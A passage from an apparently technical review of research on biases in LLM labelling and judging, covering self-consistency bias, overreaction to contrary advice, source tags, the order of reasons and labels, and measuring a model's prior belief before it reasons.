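In another version, the prompt attributed the first answer to a different LLM of similar size, and the bias disappeared. Gemma changed the answer in 33.2% of cases when it was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden, which is not a significant difference. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the bias comes from a drive for self-consistency, not from anchoring on any visible answer. That would make it different from the bias in Tversky and Kahneman's wheel-of-fortune experiment, where an arbitrary number was enough to shift people's estimates.

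However, the altered prompt also included a warning that the other LLM's accuracy was unknown, while Gemma's own answer had no such warning. The prompt therefore changed both which model had given the answer and how reliable the answer appeared to be.

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, found a similar effect by a different method. They placed the same answer to a multiple-choice question in either the user's turn or the model's turn of a chat conversation, then asked the model how likely that answer was to be correct. They did this for all four options, so the answer in the model's turn was often one the model would not have chosen.

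Across six open models, confidence was on average 16, 18 or 27 percentage points higher for answers in the model's own turn, depending on the measure. For GPT-5.2, the gaps were 8, 11 and 22 points. A model can therefore favour an answer it didn't write if the answer appears in its own turn. Some of the gap may come from wording, since one pair of prompts asked about "your answer" when it was in the model's turn and "the answer" when it wasn't.

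Moving the answer to the user's turn reduced the overconfidence but did not remove it. Only one of the four options can be right, so a model's confidence in them should add up to 100%. The totals averaged between 198% and 315% when the answer was in the model's turn, and between 135% and 243% when it was in the user's turn.

If a pipeline asks the model to check a draft label in the same conversation, the draft stays in the model's own turn. A fresh call can present the draft as part of the user's message, which Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend to reduce the bias. They tested only questions with objective answers and leave open whether subjective tasks show the same bias. Zhuang et al. (2025), in *LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators*, also found that the bias varied greatly with the prompt's wording and with whether the earlier context was kept. It grew when the models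 perceived themselves to be in control, and may be weaker in larger models.

### Advice that contradicts the model

Attributing a label to someone else can create the opposite problem. Kumaran and colleagues compared the models' changes in confidence with Bayes' rule, which gives the correct adjustment for evidence of known reliability. Suppose a model is 80% confident in option A, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time chooses option B. The model's confidence in A should become

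P(A | advice) = (0.80 × 0.30) / (0.80 × 0.30 + 0.20 × 0.70) = 0.63

The model should become less sure but keep its answer. When Gemma 3 12B could not see its first answer, contrary advice lowered its confidence on average 2.58 times as much as Bayes' rule implies. In this example, a drop that large would take the model from 80% to about 37%, so it would switch to B. Advice that agreed with the model raised its confidence 1.10 times as much as Bayes' rule implies. For GPT-4o, the ratios were 2.44 and 1.08.

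Advice no better than a coin toss still influenced Gemma. When its first answer to a two-option question was hidden and the adviser was right 50% of the time, Gemma followed contrary advice more than half the time unless its initial confidence was above about 77%. When the adviser was right 70% of the time, this threshold rose to 96%, though a model following Bayes' rule would switch only if its initial confidence was below 70%.

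The models followed contrary advice less often when they could see their own first answer, but the size of the reduction varied by model. Gemma 3 12B's rate fell from 85.0% to 39.2% of cases, while GPT-4o's fell only from 87.9% to 83.8%.

Kumaran and colleagues say they found no confirmation bias in the strict sense of giving too much weight to evidence that agrees with the model's answer. They could not test this properly when the first answer was visible, because the model was usually more than 90% confident already, which left little room for an increase. They suggest that the model may react strongly to disagreement because training on human ratings can teach models to defer to people.

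Both errors could affect a labelling pipeline that reviews its own labels. Suppose a model has labelled the bus comment "not toxic", and a second prompt asks it to check. If the prompt shows that label as the model's own, the model may keep it too readily. The model may also switch too readily if the prompt says that another annotator chose "toxic", even if that annotator is unreliable. Neither error can happen if the checking call includes only the comment and the guideline, and a program compares the two labels afterwards.

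These experiments don't include the models' reasons. Gemma replied with a single letter, so we can't tell from its results whether seeing an answer also makes a model collect one-sided evidence.

### Removing earlier replies from longer conversations

*What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models do better when they can't see their earlier replies. It used conversations in which a user reveals the details of a task bit by bit, so a model may commit to an answer before it has all the information. The researchers replaced each of the model's earlier replies with "Acknowledged", kept the user's messages as they were, and had the model write its final reply again. They tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5.

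Scores rose by an average of only 0.027 on a 0-to-1 scale across 2,973 conversations. To check whether the shorter prompt caused the gain, the team repeated "Acknowledged" until it matched the length of each original reply. In the 264 conversations used for this check, the gain was 0.068 with the padding and 0.069 without it, so prompt length was not the reason.

Li and colleagues then replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations where the model had done worse than when it received the whole task at once. In 63.7% of these conversations, at least one replacement improved the result, although most replacements changed nothing. Some of this improvement was probably due to chance, because the team had selected conversations with poor results and made several attempts at each. In a smaller test with one model, Qwen3-14B, editing a reply helped more than regenerating the conversation without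 edits.

The small average gain could be the net result of larger gains and losses. The tasks included writing code and database queries, where an earlier reply may contain useful work as well as mistakes. A draft label contains much less that would be useful in a later call. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) also found that models often did about as well when given far less of the conversation, and that they relied too heavily on their own past responses. In one example, a user asked a model to switch to a different method of plotting data, and the model introduced a bug by carrying over a setting from its earlier code.

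### Source tags on summaries

The source tags in *Faithful or Fabricated?* are cues rather than answers. The paper calls them "labels", but they contain no verdict, unlike a gold label in the prompt or a label the model wrote itself. They resemble the metadata that often comes with dataset items, such as the name of an author or a website.

Five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters each compared 1,000 pairs of summaries. In the main tests, both summaries in a pair had the same content. Two people who checked 100 pairs called 94 and 92 of them ties. A judge could choose summary 1, summary 2 or a tie, and saw each pair under five conditions:

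| Condition | Tags on the summaries |
|---|---|
| Blind | None |
| Truth | Summary 1 "LLM", summary 2 "traditional machine learning" |
| Flip | The same tags, swapped |
| Placebo | Credible-looking tags that carry no information |
| Reveal-After | Flip tags first, then Truth tags after the verdict |

The names come from the original set-up, in which the summaries had different sources. In the main tests, an LLM wrote both summaries, so one of the "Truth" tags was also false.

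The researchers compared three ways of judging. In the baseline, the judge gave a verdict and a short explanation. A structured version told it to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency. The third, Proof-Before-Preference, has three steps:

1. The judge writes a note on each summary for each of the four criteria, quoting the passages that support it. It gives no verdict, and can't edit the notes afterwards.
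2. It scores each summary from 0 to 5 on each criterion, using only those notes.
3. It adds up the scores and ranks the summaries, or calls a tie.

To measure anchoring, the researchers compared each judge's verdicts with and without tags. Let F be the increase in the share of verdicts for the summary that the tags favour, O the increase for the other summary and T the increase in ties. A share that falls counts as zero. Then

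anchoring = F / (F + O + T)

This ratio gives the direction of a change but not its size. The baseline judges never called a tie, so any verdicts that one summary lost went to the other, and the ratio could only be 0 or 1. Its value of 1.00 for every baseline judge with Truth tags therefore does not show complete anchoring. Under Proof-Before-Preference the ratio ranged from 0.00 to 0.77. The 0.77 came from 10 more verdicts per thousand for the favoured summary and 3 more for the other.

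The verdicts are easier to interpret. This table gives the share of pairs for which judges chose summary 1, from the judge with the lowest share to the judge with the highest.

| Condition | Baseline | Structured | Proof-Before-Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | 46–55% | 10–21% | 3–9% |
| Truth | 75–100% | 66–92% | 4–9% |
| Flip | 75–100% | 65–90% | 4–9% |
| Placebo | 23–100% | 13–88% | 4–10% |

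Adding tags greatly changed the verdicts under the first two protocols but hardly changed them under Proof-Before-Preference. The paper gives no confidence intervals, but with 1,000 pairs per judge, chance variation in any of these shares is about three percentage points at most, so sampling noise does not explain the large differences. A different prompt or dataset could still change them.

The table also casts doubt on whether the judges were following the tags. If they preferred whichever summary carried the "LLM" tag, swapping the tags should have moved their choices to summary 2. Instead, they chose summary 1 about as often as before. With placebo tags, four of the five baseline judges also favoured summary 1, while Qwen2.5-7B chose summary 2 in 77% of cases. The presence of tags clearly affected the verdicts, but perhaps by triggering a preference for one position in the prompt. The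 paper doesn't resolve this, because its method section treats summary 2 as the one Flip tags favour, while an appendix table treats summary 1 that way.

The structured protocol did not help, and with Truth tags it produced larger shifts than the baseline. But this isn't good evidence against reasoning first, because a judge that follows the published prompt gives its verdict before its explanation and has no field for notes on the criteria.

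### Whether the tags changed the reasons

The researchers also looked for changes in the explanations when the verdict stayed the same. They converted each explanation into a vector of numbers that represents its meaning, called an embedding, and measured the distance between the versions with and without tags. The distance runs from 0 for the same meaning to 1 for the greatest possible difference:

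distance = (1 − cosine similarity) / 2

The reported distances are about 0.75 to 0.81. But a distance of 0.75 requires a cosine similarity of −0.5, which would be very unusual for two English explanations of the same summaries. The numbers may instead be the share of explanations that changed by more than some threshold, which the paper also defines.

Another measure scored each explanation 1 if it was closer in meaning to a description of the side the tag favoured, and 0 if it was closer to a description of the other side. The most affected judge, Mistral-7B, averaged about 0.43. Choosing at random would give 0.5, so without a score for explanations from the blind condition, this doesn't show that the tags influenced the reasons. The experiment is stronger evidence that tags change verdicts than that judges then rationalise those verdicts.

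### Changing the verdict after a reveal

In the Reveal-After condition, judges gave a verdict with Flip tags, then saw the Truth tags and could revise it. Baseline judges changed 76–85% of their verdicts and structured judges changed 76–82%, while judges under Proof-Before-Preference changed only 5–22%.

Anchoring on the revealed tags alone probably doesn't explain the high figures. Baseline Mistral-7B and Zephyr-7B chose summary 1 for all 1,000 pairs, both with Flip tags and with Truth tags. If the reveal test started from the same verdicts, every change must have been away from summary 1, even though the judges always chose summary 1 when they saw Truth tags from the start.

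The judges may have been reacting to the correction itself, or to a second request for a verdict. Models can treat either as a hint that their first answer was wrong, much as Gemma overreacted to contrary advice. The experiment had no control that asked the judges to reconsider without revealing anything. Such a control would separate these explanations.

The low figures for Proof-Before-Preference also have more than one possible cause. The protocol tells the judge to score only from notes that it can't edit, so a judge that follows instructions has nothing to revise. Locking the notes is an advantage if they are sound, but it would preserve the bias if the tags had already influenced them.

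### What Proof-Before-Preference hides, and what it costs

The published prompts show the tags under all three protocols. In Proof-Before-Preference, the tags are visible while the judge writes its notes and remain visible when it is told to use only those notes. The protocol is therefore closer to making two calls in one conversation than to giving a verdict stage only the rationale. It also differs from the baseline in its criteria, quotations, numerical scores and number of steps. The experiment doesn't test these differences separately, so it can't show that writing evidence before the verdict caused the improvement.

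Developers can hide source tags, so Proof-Before-Preference may be more useful for cues in the text itself, which they can't remove without rewriting the item. When the researchers padded one summary with redundant text or gave it a more confident tone, judges using the protocol were affected least and structured judges were affected most.

The protocol's resistance to tags may partly reflect a tendency to call ties. Without tags, judges using the protocol called 82–94% of pairs a tie. This was usually correct, since the human checkers did the same. But a judge that called every pair a tie would be unaffected by tags and also useless. Adding up scores from 0 to 5 makes ties likely when two summaries are similar, and a small influence from the tags may not be enough to change any score. The option of a tie doesn't fully explain the resistance, because structured judges also called 71–84% of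 untagged pairs a tie, but changed most of those verdicts when the tags appeared.

Judges using the protocol must still be able to recognise the better summary when one really is better. An appendix compares LLM summaries with those from four older programs that extract sentences from the source. The judges chose the LLM summary in at least 97% of cases, and usually in all of them. However, the appendix doesn't name the protocol they used, and the results contain no ties, which fits the baseline's behaviour but not Proof-Before-Preference's. These pairs also have no human labels, so agreement among the judges is the only sign that they were right.

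## Experiments that swap the order of reasons and label in one response

Researchers test the effect of output order by giving a model the same task twice, asking for the label before the reasons in one version and after them in the other. Order makes a large difference in arithmetic but a small one in most labelling tasks, where label-first output is sometimes more accurate.

### Early tests with LLM judges

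In *A Closer Look into Automatic Evaluation Using Large Language Models*, Chiang and Lee (2023) had a 2023 version of ChatGPT rate news summaries and conversational replies. They prompted it to give either a number and then an explanation, or an analysis and then a number. They averaged 20 ratings per text and calculated the correlation between these averages and human ratings, where 1 is a perfect correlation and 0 is none.

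| Texts | Quality | Label-first | Reason-first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | Coherence | 0.557 | 0.635 |
| Summaries | Consistency | 0.473 | 0.537 |
| Summaries | Fluency | 0.451 | 0.479 |
| Summaries | Relevance | 0.509 | 0.444 |
| Replies | Naturalness | 0.524 | 0.573 |
| Replies | Coherence | 0.477 | 0.486 |
| Replies | Engagingness | 0.567 | 0.628 |
| Replies | Groundedness | 0.580 | 0.725 |

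Reason-first ratings were closer to the human ones on seven of the eight qualities, but Chiang and Lee did not consider either order significantly better. They suggest a developer could use both and average the results. On a second measure, which compares rankings, each order did better on two of the four qualities of summaries. For replies, their table gives the two orders identical values to three decimal places on all four qualities, which looks more like a copying error than a coincidence.

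The model's ratings were closer to people's when the prompt asked for reasons, even if the model gave the number first. Across the eight qualities, the correlation with human ratings averaged 0.394 when the prompt asked for a number alone, 0.517 label-first and 0.563 reason-first. So nearly three-quarters of the gain appeared when the model chose the number before writing any reasons. Chiang and Lee suggest that a model that has to explain its rating picks one that is easier to explain, which tends to be closer to what people choose. The wording of the prompt may also have helped, because removing the instruction to give only a score mostly raised the correlations, although ChatGPT still usually replied with just a number. Whatever the cause, comparing reason-first output with bare labels can greatly exaggerate the effect of order.

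Chen, Chu and Nakayama (2024), in *LLM as a Scorer*, found that order could shift scores by more than two points on a ten-point scale. They collected 25 sets of LLM-written dialogues, each with at least one problem such as repetition or contradiction. Four OpenAI models scored every set from 1 (no issues) to 10 (severe problems), ten times per prompt. When the prompt described a JSON format, gpt-4-0613 averaged 3.26 with the score first and 5.34 with the reasons first. The average for the older of two GPT-3.5 models rose from 4.66 to 5.78. The average for the newer gpt-4-1106-preview did not rise; it was 7.69 with the score first and 7.54 with the reasons first.

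Chen and colleagues had no human ratings for comparison, so their results show that order can change scores but not whether the change makes them more accurate. Judges that gave reasons first gave higher scores, which meant they rated the dialogues as worse. Those harsher scores may have been correct, since every set of dialogues had known problems. But the study included no problem-free dialogues, so it could not show whether these judges would have rated good dialogues more harshly too.

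The prompt also contained five special rules, one of which gave the number of issues priority over their impact. Only a judge that writes its reasons first has a list of issues to count when it scores. When Chen and colleagues removed the rules and scored one dialogue set again, most scores fell and the differences between prompts shrank. Giving reasons first may therefore have helped the models apply the rules, rather than protecting them from confirmation bias. That would still be useful in labelling, where guidelines often contain such rules.

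### Labels that depend on quoted evidence

Elbakian and Carton (2025), in *Retrieving Versus Understanding Extractive Evidence in Few-Shot Learning*, asked GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro to label 300 items from each of five datasets and to list quotations supporting each label. The table gives the percentage of labels that matched the gold labels when the label came first and when the quotations came first.

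| Dataset | What the model labels | GPT-4, label-first | GPT-4, reason-first | Gemini, label-first | Gemini, reason-first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiRC | Whether an answer to a reading question is true | 89.7 | 86.1 | 88.5 | 87.4 |
| SciFact | Whether an abstract supports a scientific claim | 87.0 | 83.3 | 83.7 | 84.1 |
| WikiAttack | Whether a Wikipedia comment is a personal attack | 79.0 | 74.3 | 72.8 | 69.0 |
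| Evidence Inference | How two medical treatments compare | 87.0 | 88.8 | 83.9 | 83.1 |
| HealthFC | Whether a review or trial supports a health claim | 83.5 | 78.3 | 80.9 | 81.9 |

GPT-4 was more accurate on four of the five datasets when it gave the label first, and by 3.1 percentage points on average. Elbakian and Carton report significant differences in favour of label-first for GPT-4 on MultiRC, SciFact and HealthFC, and no significant differences for Gemini. They nevertheless write in their introduction that order does not matter.

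The evidence for a label-first advantage is weaker than it looks. With two independent samples of 300 items, chance would often produce gaps of three or four points. A test that compares the two orders item by item can detect smaller differences, but the paper doesn't name the test behind these results. The reason-first percentages also leave out items for which the model returned no valid quotation. GPT-4 returned none for 40% of the Evidence Inference items, so its reason-first score of 88.8% is 159 correct labels out of 179. GPT-4 did better reason-first only on this dataset, and the missing items may have been harder. The same exclusion removed 15% of the HealthFC items.

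If the disadvantage is real, the output format may explain part of it. In SciFact, a model should quote evidence if an abstract supports or contradicts the claim, and leave the list of quotations empty if the abstract has no relevant information. A model that fills in this list first has therefore already decided whether the label is "no information", and it will tend to find something to quote because it is looking for evidence.

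When GPT-4 gave its reasons first on SciFact, about 84% of what it quoted matched the evidence people had marked if its label was correct, but only 12% matched if the label was wrong. In 30 of the 50 wrong cases, GPT-4 had found the evidence people marked but still chose the wrong label, and it chose correctly when the prompt supplied that evidence. Elbakian and Carton attribute these errors to misleading extra quotations. They didn't analyse the label-first errors in the same way, so their analysis doesn't show that the order caused the errors.

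A labelling prompt can create the same problem. If a developer asks a model to quote the insulting parts of the bus comment before labelling it, the model will probably quote "another genius", which makes "toxic" the natural label. The earlier example avoided this by asking for both a hostile and a harmless reading of each phrase. Quoting phrases doesn't require the model to weigh the evidence, so these results may not apply to prompts that ask for both readings.

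### Accuracy and faithfulness across 75 models

*Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale on the Faithfulness* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) tested both orders on a much larger group of models, using e-SNLI and two sets of common-sense questions. Giving reasons before the label typically improved neither the accuracy of the labels nor the faithfulness of the explanations.

They measured faithfulness by making small changes to the items:

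1. The model labels an item and explains the label.
2. The researchers insert a random adjective or adverb into the item, and the model labels and explains the new version in a fresh context.
3. They record whether the label changed and whether the new explanation mentions the inserted word.

In one example, a text described an older man sweeping the ground while someone entered a building, and the task was to judge whether the text implied that the man was outdoors. Inserting "greyish" before "building" changed Qwen2.5-72B's label from "neutral" (99.8%) to "entailment" (93.8%). The model's new explanation was that sweeping the ground implies being outdoors, and it did not mention the inserted word.

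A faithful model should mention inserted words that change its label more often than words that don't. Let h be the share of label-changing words that the explanations mention, and m the share of the other words. Siegel and colleagues measured h and m under five instructions about length, from "very concise" to "very comprehensive", because a longer explanation mentions more of everything. They plotted the five pairs and calculated the area under the boundary that encloses them, which they call F-AUROC. A score of 0.5 means that the mentions say nothing about which words mattered, and 1 is perfect. With only one pair of values, the formula would be

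F-AUROC = 0.5 + (h − m) / 2

If explanations mentioned 40% of the label-changing words and 10% of the others, the score would be 0.65.

Larger models in the same family scored higher on both accuracy and faithfulness. But the link between size and faithfulness may depend on the measure. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tested whether a model's explanations help another model predict what the first will do. Explanations from larger models helped more in the Qwen 3 family, but proprietary models showed no clear trend.

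Siegel and colleagues suggest that order made little difference because the models could do these tasks without reasoning in advance. Their measure tests whether an explanation describes what influenced the label, which an explanation written afterwards can also do. They distinguish this from causal faithfulness, where the label depends on the written reasoning. Only reasons written before the label can be causally faithful, so the measure would miss this advantage of writing them first. It also doesn't check whether an explanation is balanced, so a one-sided explanation passes if it mentions the right word.

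### Judging the evidence before the conclusion

A related experiment reversed the order of two questions in a conversation. Sadhu, Shahad and Marino (2026), in *DERELAB*, tested whether models revise a conclusion when they receive new facts. The conversations use made-up words so that models can't rely on what they already know. For example, a conversation might establish that kitylus normally fly and that Deraw is a kitylu, then add that Deraw is an exception. After each new fact, the model answered two questions:

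- The conclusion question: does the hypothesis hold (yes, no or unknown)?
- The effect question: did the new fact strengthen the hypothesis, weaken it or have no effect?

Sadhu and colleagues normally asked the conclusion question before the effect question, but reversed the order for six models. Putting the effect question first resembles reason-first labelling, because the effect question is about what the evidence shows. However, its answer is a fixed option rather than a free-text reason, and the two answers are separate replies.

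The "bias gap" measures confirmation bias in cases where a model has just answered "yes". It is the model's accuracy on facts that support that answer minus its accuracy on facts that should overturn it. The table also gives the share of overturning facts that each model correctly described as weakening the hypothesis.

| Model | Bias gap, conclusion first | Bias gap, effect first | Weakening recognised, conclusion first | Weakening recognised, effect first |
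|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.088 | 0.082 | 97.0% | 26.4% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.082 | 0.105 | 88.7% | 20.9% |
| Gemma-4-MoE | −0.007 | 0.259 | 73.2% | 28.8% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.597 | 0.840 | 0.0% | 34.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.670 | 0.816 | 80.3% | 41.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.224 | 0.305 | 66.5% | 53.3% |

Judging the evidence first did not reduce confirmation bias. The gap grew in five of the six models, and five also became worse at recognising weakening facts. Three of them scored below the 33% expected from random guessing, so they were probably making a systematic error, such as answering "no effect" too often. This could explain the larger gaps, because a model that wrongly answers "no effect" may then keep its "yes" to be consistent.

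Sadhu and colleagues give two explanations for why the effect answers are better in the normal order. In the main text, they describe the conclusion question as a scaffold that prompts reasoning useful for both answers. In an appendix, they attribute much of the improvement to post-hoc rationalisation, because a model that has just changed its answer to "no" can easily infer that the new fact weakened the hypothesis.

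Rationalisation is consistent with the results for Gemma-4-31B, which usually gave the correct conclusion first, but less so with those for Qwen3-32B. Qwen3-32B revised its conclusion correctly in only 30.7% of these cases but correctly answered that the fact weakened the hypothesis in 80.3%, so in at least 49% it gave a wrong conclusion and then correctly identified the evidence against it. If it had been rationalising, it should have answered that the fact did not weaken its conclusion. The conclusion question may simply have drawn the model's attention to the hypothesis before it judged the fact's effect.

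Gemma-4-E4B, the smallest Gemma model in the test, behaved differently. It never recognised a weakening fact when it gave its conclusion first, but did so about a third of the time when the effect question came first. The appendix suggests that committing to "yes" interfered with how the model judged the evidence, the problem that reason-first labelling aims to prevent. The main text instead attributes the result to a failure to use the answer options.

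### When committing early helps

Whether reason-first labels are more accurate depends on how good the model's quick answer already is. Suppose there are two possible labels, and the model picks the right one a share q of the time when it labels first. When it writes reasons first, let r be the share of rationales that point to the right label, and f the share of labels that follow the rationale. Reason-first accuracy is then

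r × f + (1 − r) × (1 − f)

Suppose, with invented values, that the model's quick answers are correct 87% of the time (q = 0.87), its rationales support the correct label 90% of the time (r = 0.90), and it follows its rationales 95% of the time (f = 0.95). Reason-first accuracy is then 0.86, slightly lower than the accuracy of the quick answers, because the model sometimes fails to follow its rationales. With the same q and f, r would have to exceed 0.91 for the reasons to help. Giving the label first can therefore produce more correct labels when the quick answer is good and the reasons add new chances for error.

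The formula also helps explain why arithmetic is different. Yu and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The model solved only about 23% of them when it had to answer first, so useful steps could improve the result greatly. Answering first cut its accuracy by up to 67% relative to reasoning first. In Elbakian and Carton's tests, by contrast, label-first accuracy was already between 73% and 90%.

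A model that could write in any order also settled its answers later on harder problems. Yu and colleagues tracked LLaDA, a diffusion model that can fill in the parts of a text in any order, over 256 steps. Even with the answer placed at the top of the output, LLaDA fixed the answer to a simple addition at about step 10 and the answer to a nested calculation at about step 203. It still got only one of the nested calculations, the hardest problems, right.

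A model that gives its label before its reasons can be accurate on average and still be biased on a particular kind of item. For example, it might label most comments correctly but call every sarcastic one toxic. Writing the reasons first might correct this error or repeat it, so a developer worried about bias needs to compare the two orders on the items where they expect bias.

The order that produces the best labels may not produce the best reasons. In the e-SNLI experiment, explaining first slightly reduced label accuracy but made the explanations much better. None of the later comparisons in this section had people grade free-text reasons in both orders, so they are of little help to a developer who plans to train a model on the reasons.

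### How output formats set the order

A JSON schema that lists "label" above "reason" can make the model write the label first without anyone noticing, as in the study-goal example. Yu and colleagues cite *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam et al., 2024) in connection with this problem. An instruction elsewhere in the prompt to think carefully first doesn't give the model a place to write its reasoning before the label.

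A schema can also put the reasons first. *JSONSchemaBench* (2025), a benchmark for software that produces structured output, reuses maths prompts from a rebuttal of Tam and colleagues' paper. These prompts instruct the model to fill in a "reasoning" field and then an "answer" field, so the benchmark can test structured output without forcing the model to answer before it reasons.

Some formats leave out the reasoning altogether. In *Capacity, Not Format* (2026), GPT-4o-mini solved 51% of a set of hard maths problems when it could write any valid JSON, nine points below ordinary step-by-step reasoning, though the difference was not statistically significant. When it had to reply through a function call, which passes values directly to a program, it wrote no reasoning before sending the values, and its accuracy fell to 10%. A labelling system that collects labels through function calls could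 have the same problem, and adding a reason field after the label would not solve it.

Enforcing a format can also reduce accuracy for reasons unrelated to field order. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) compared asking for JSON with forcing the model to produce it. Asking changed accuracy by between −5.7 and +3.4 percentage points across three models. Enforcement lowered it by a further 1.2 points for Qwen3-8B, 4.4 for gpt-oss-20b and 25.3 for Llama-3.1-8B. A comparison between free-text reasoning and label-first JSON would mix this loss with the effect of order. A fair test would enforce the same schema in both versions and swap only the two fields. Researchers should also check the raw responses, because a model may not follow the requested order and a program may rearrange the fields when it saves them.

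### Models that reason before they respond

The order comparisons above all used models that did not reason before their visible response. The position of the label field may matter less for models that do, but the evidence is only indirect. Sadhu and colleagues ran Qwen3-32B with and without its thinking mode, which lets it reason before it answers. In the normal question order, thinking cut the bias gap from 0.670 to 0.008. They did not reverse the order with thinking on, so they can't show whether the remaining bias depended on the order.

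Enforcing JSON fit the same pattern, since it lowered scores much less for Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b, which can reason before responding, than for Llama-3.1-8B, which can't. Three models are too few to separate the effect of reasoning from other differences between them. The smaller drop also depends on letting the model finish reasoning. Qwen3-8B scored only 27.2% in an early run because the run cut its reasoning short.

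A direct test could ask a model such as Qwen3-32B for the label and reason in both orders, with thinking on and off. If thinking protects the label from the effect of order, swapping the order should change fewer labels when thinking is on. Researchers would also need to compare the visible reasons.

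## Measurements of what the model believes before it reasons

The main objection to reason-first labelling is that a model may choose a label before it starts writing the rationale, so that the rationale only justifies that choice. This could explain why swapping the order of the label and rationale changed so few labels in many of the experiments above.

To test the objection, researchers estimate the model's prior belief from the answers it gives without reasoning first, or from its activations, the numbers it computes internally as it reads a prompt.

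### Belief as the probability of an immediate answer

Wan and colleagues used immediate answers to multiple-choice questions. For each option, they took the average log probability of its tokens, then rescaled the results into probabilities that add up to 1. This gives P(Aᵢ | Q), the model's belief in option i. They measured the strength of the belief by its normalised entropy:

H = −(1 / log n) × Σ P(Aᵢ | Q) log P(Aᵢ | Q)

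Here n is the number of options. H is 0 when one option has all the probability and 1 when all options are equally likely, so low entropy means a strong belief.

Suppose a model gives the bus comment probabilities of 0.90 for "toxic", 0.07 for "not toxic" and 0.03 for "unclear". H is then 0.35. A model with probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 has an H of 0.98, which means it has almost no preference.

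Entropy doesn't show whether the favoured label is right, so Wan and colleagues subtracted the log probability of the correct option from that of the most likely wrong one. If the gold label is "not toxic", both models favour the wrong label, but the first does so more confidently and scores log(0.90 / 0.07) = 2.55, while the second scores log(0.40 / 0.35) = 0.13.

They then split reasoning into two stages, from question to rationale and from rationale to answer. Four other models read each rationale and voted on which option it supported. If the rationale supported a wrong option, the error came from the first stage. If the model's final answer differed from the option its rationale supported, the second stage had failed.

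Most of the detailed results are for Mistral-7B on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday-knowledge questions with five options each. When the model's belief was stronger, its rationales were shorter and more often supported its immediate answer. They also contained more about the option they supported and less about why the others were wrong.

An unbiased model could show the same pattern, because an easy question needs little explanation and a confident first answer to it is usually right. Questions on which the model was confidently wrong are better evidence of bias. As its belief in a wrong option grew, its accuracy after reasoning fell steadily, but its final answers matched its rationales at a fairly stable rate. First-stage errors therefore made up a growing share of all errors. The model argued for the wrong option and then chose it, as in the worked example with the one-sided rationales.

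Prior belief also affected the second stage. Wan and colleagues had Mistral-7B and OLMo2-7B answer from each other's rationales, using only cases where the rationale contradicted the answering model's immediate answer. The answering model followed the rationale 38–51% of the time when its own belief was strong and 57–83% when it was weak. A verdict stage that runs on a different model may therefore contradict the rationale more often than was assumed in the worked example. That can be an improvement when the rationale is wrong, but the team measured only agreement with the rationale.

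In three combinations of model and dataset, final answers matched the rationale about 95–98% of the time when one of its steps stated a conclusion, and 78–87% of the time when none did. Notes without an overall judgement, like those on the bus comment, probably leave more of the decision to the verdict stage, where the model's prior belief can then have more influence.

### Accuracy on commonsense and mathematics

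Reasoning helped much more on AQuA, a set of algebra problems with five options, than on CommonsenseQA. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | CommonsenseQA, immediate | CommonsenseQA, after reasoning | AQuA, immediate | AQuA, after reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 71.1 | 69.0 | 21.7 | 34.3 |
| Llama3-8B | 70.5 | 74.2 | 29.1 | 48.0 |
| OLMo2-7B | 62.3 | 76.6 | 24.4 | 52.8 |

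Wan and colleagues attribute the difference partly to confirmation bias, which they expect to be stronger on questions that depend on interpretation and recall. But reasoning would help more with algebra even if no model were biased, because the immediate answers, as with the GSM8K problems, were poor and left far more room to improve. Their accuracy on AQuA was close to the 20% expected from guessing.

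The team ranked six datasets by how vulnerable it judged each to be to confirmation bias. Mistral-7B's gains from reasoning almost follow this ranking, although the team writes that they follow it strictly. SocialIQA, which covers social situations, and PIQA, which covers everyday physics, are out of order. Reasoning changed accuracy by +0.2 percentage points on SocialIQA and by −0.8 on PIQA, which the team ranked as less vulnerable.

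A comparison within a single set of questions, StrategyQA, is more informative. Its 229 yes-or-no questions require a model to recall facts and combine them. When the prompt supplied the facts, the gain from reasoning rose from 3.5 to 7.4 points for Mistral-7B and from 2.6 to 5.7 for Llama3-8B, but fell from 3.5 to 2.6 for OLMo2-7B. Supplying facts should reduce selective recall, so the larger gains for Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B fit the bias explanation. But with so few questions, differences this size could easily be due to chance.

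All of this evidence is correlational. Nobody changed a model's belief while keeping the question the same, and a question's difficulty can affect both the strength of the belief and the length of the rationale. The models had only 7 to 8 billion parameters, and every question was multiple choice.

### When an immediate answer is a poor measure of belief

Forcing an immediate answer can create a preference that the model would not otherwise show. *The First Token Is Not the Verdict* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) studied LLM judges that compare two responses. Three Qwen3 judges did not start their reply with a verdict on 12% to 49% of pairs. When the researchers read a verdict from the first token anyway, it mostly reflected which response came first. Swapping the responses reversed 89.7% of these forced verdicts, compared with 47.5% when the judge could finish its reply.

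Wan and colleagues scored the whole text of each option rather than the first token, so these figures don't apply directly to their method. A developer who measures prior belief from a forced label should still repeat the measurement with the options in a different order. If the favoured label changes with the order, the probabilities are a poor measure of the model's prior belief about the item.

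The measurement also has to come before the reasoning. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) points out that when a format puts the reasoning first, the model has usually committed to a verdict in its prose by the time it reaches the verdict field. The probability of the verdict token then shows how clearly the prose favoured one label, not what the model believed before it reasoned.

### Predicting the answer from activations

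The experiments in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* avoid forced answers by looking inside the model. They covered five models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters and four yes-or-no tasks. For each model and task, the researchers built a probe, a simple classifier that reads activations:

1. They recorded the activations at the last token of the prompt for 500 questions, then let the model reason and answer.
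2. They averaged the activations for questions the model went on to answer "yes", did the same for "no", and subtracted one average from the other. The result is a direction that points from "no" to "yes".
3. They scored 500 new questions by how closely their activations lined up with this direction.

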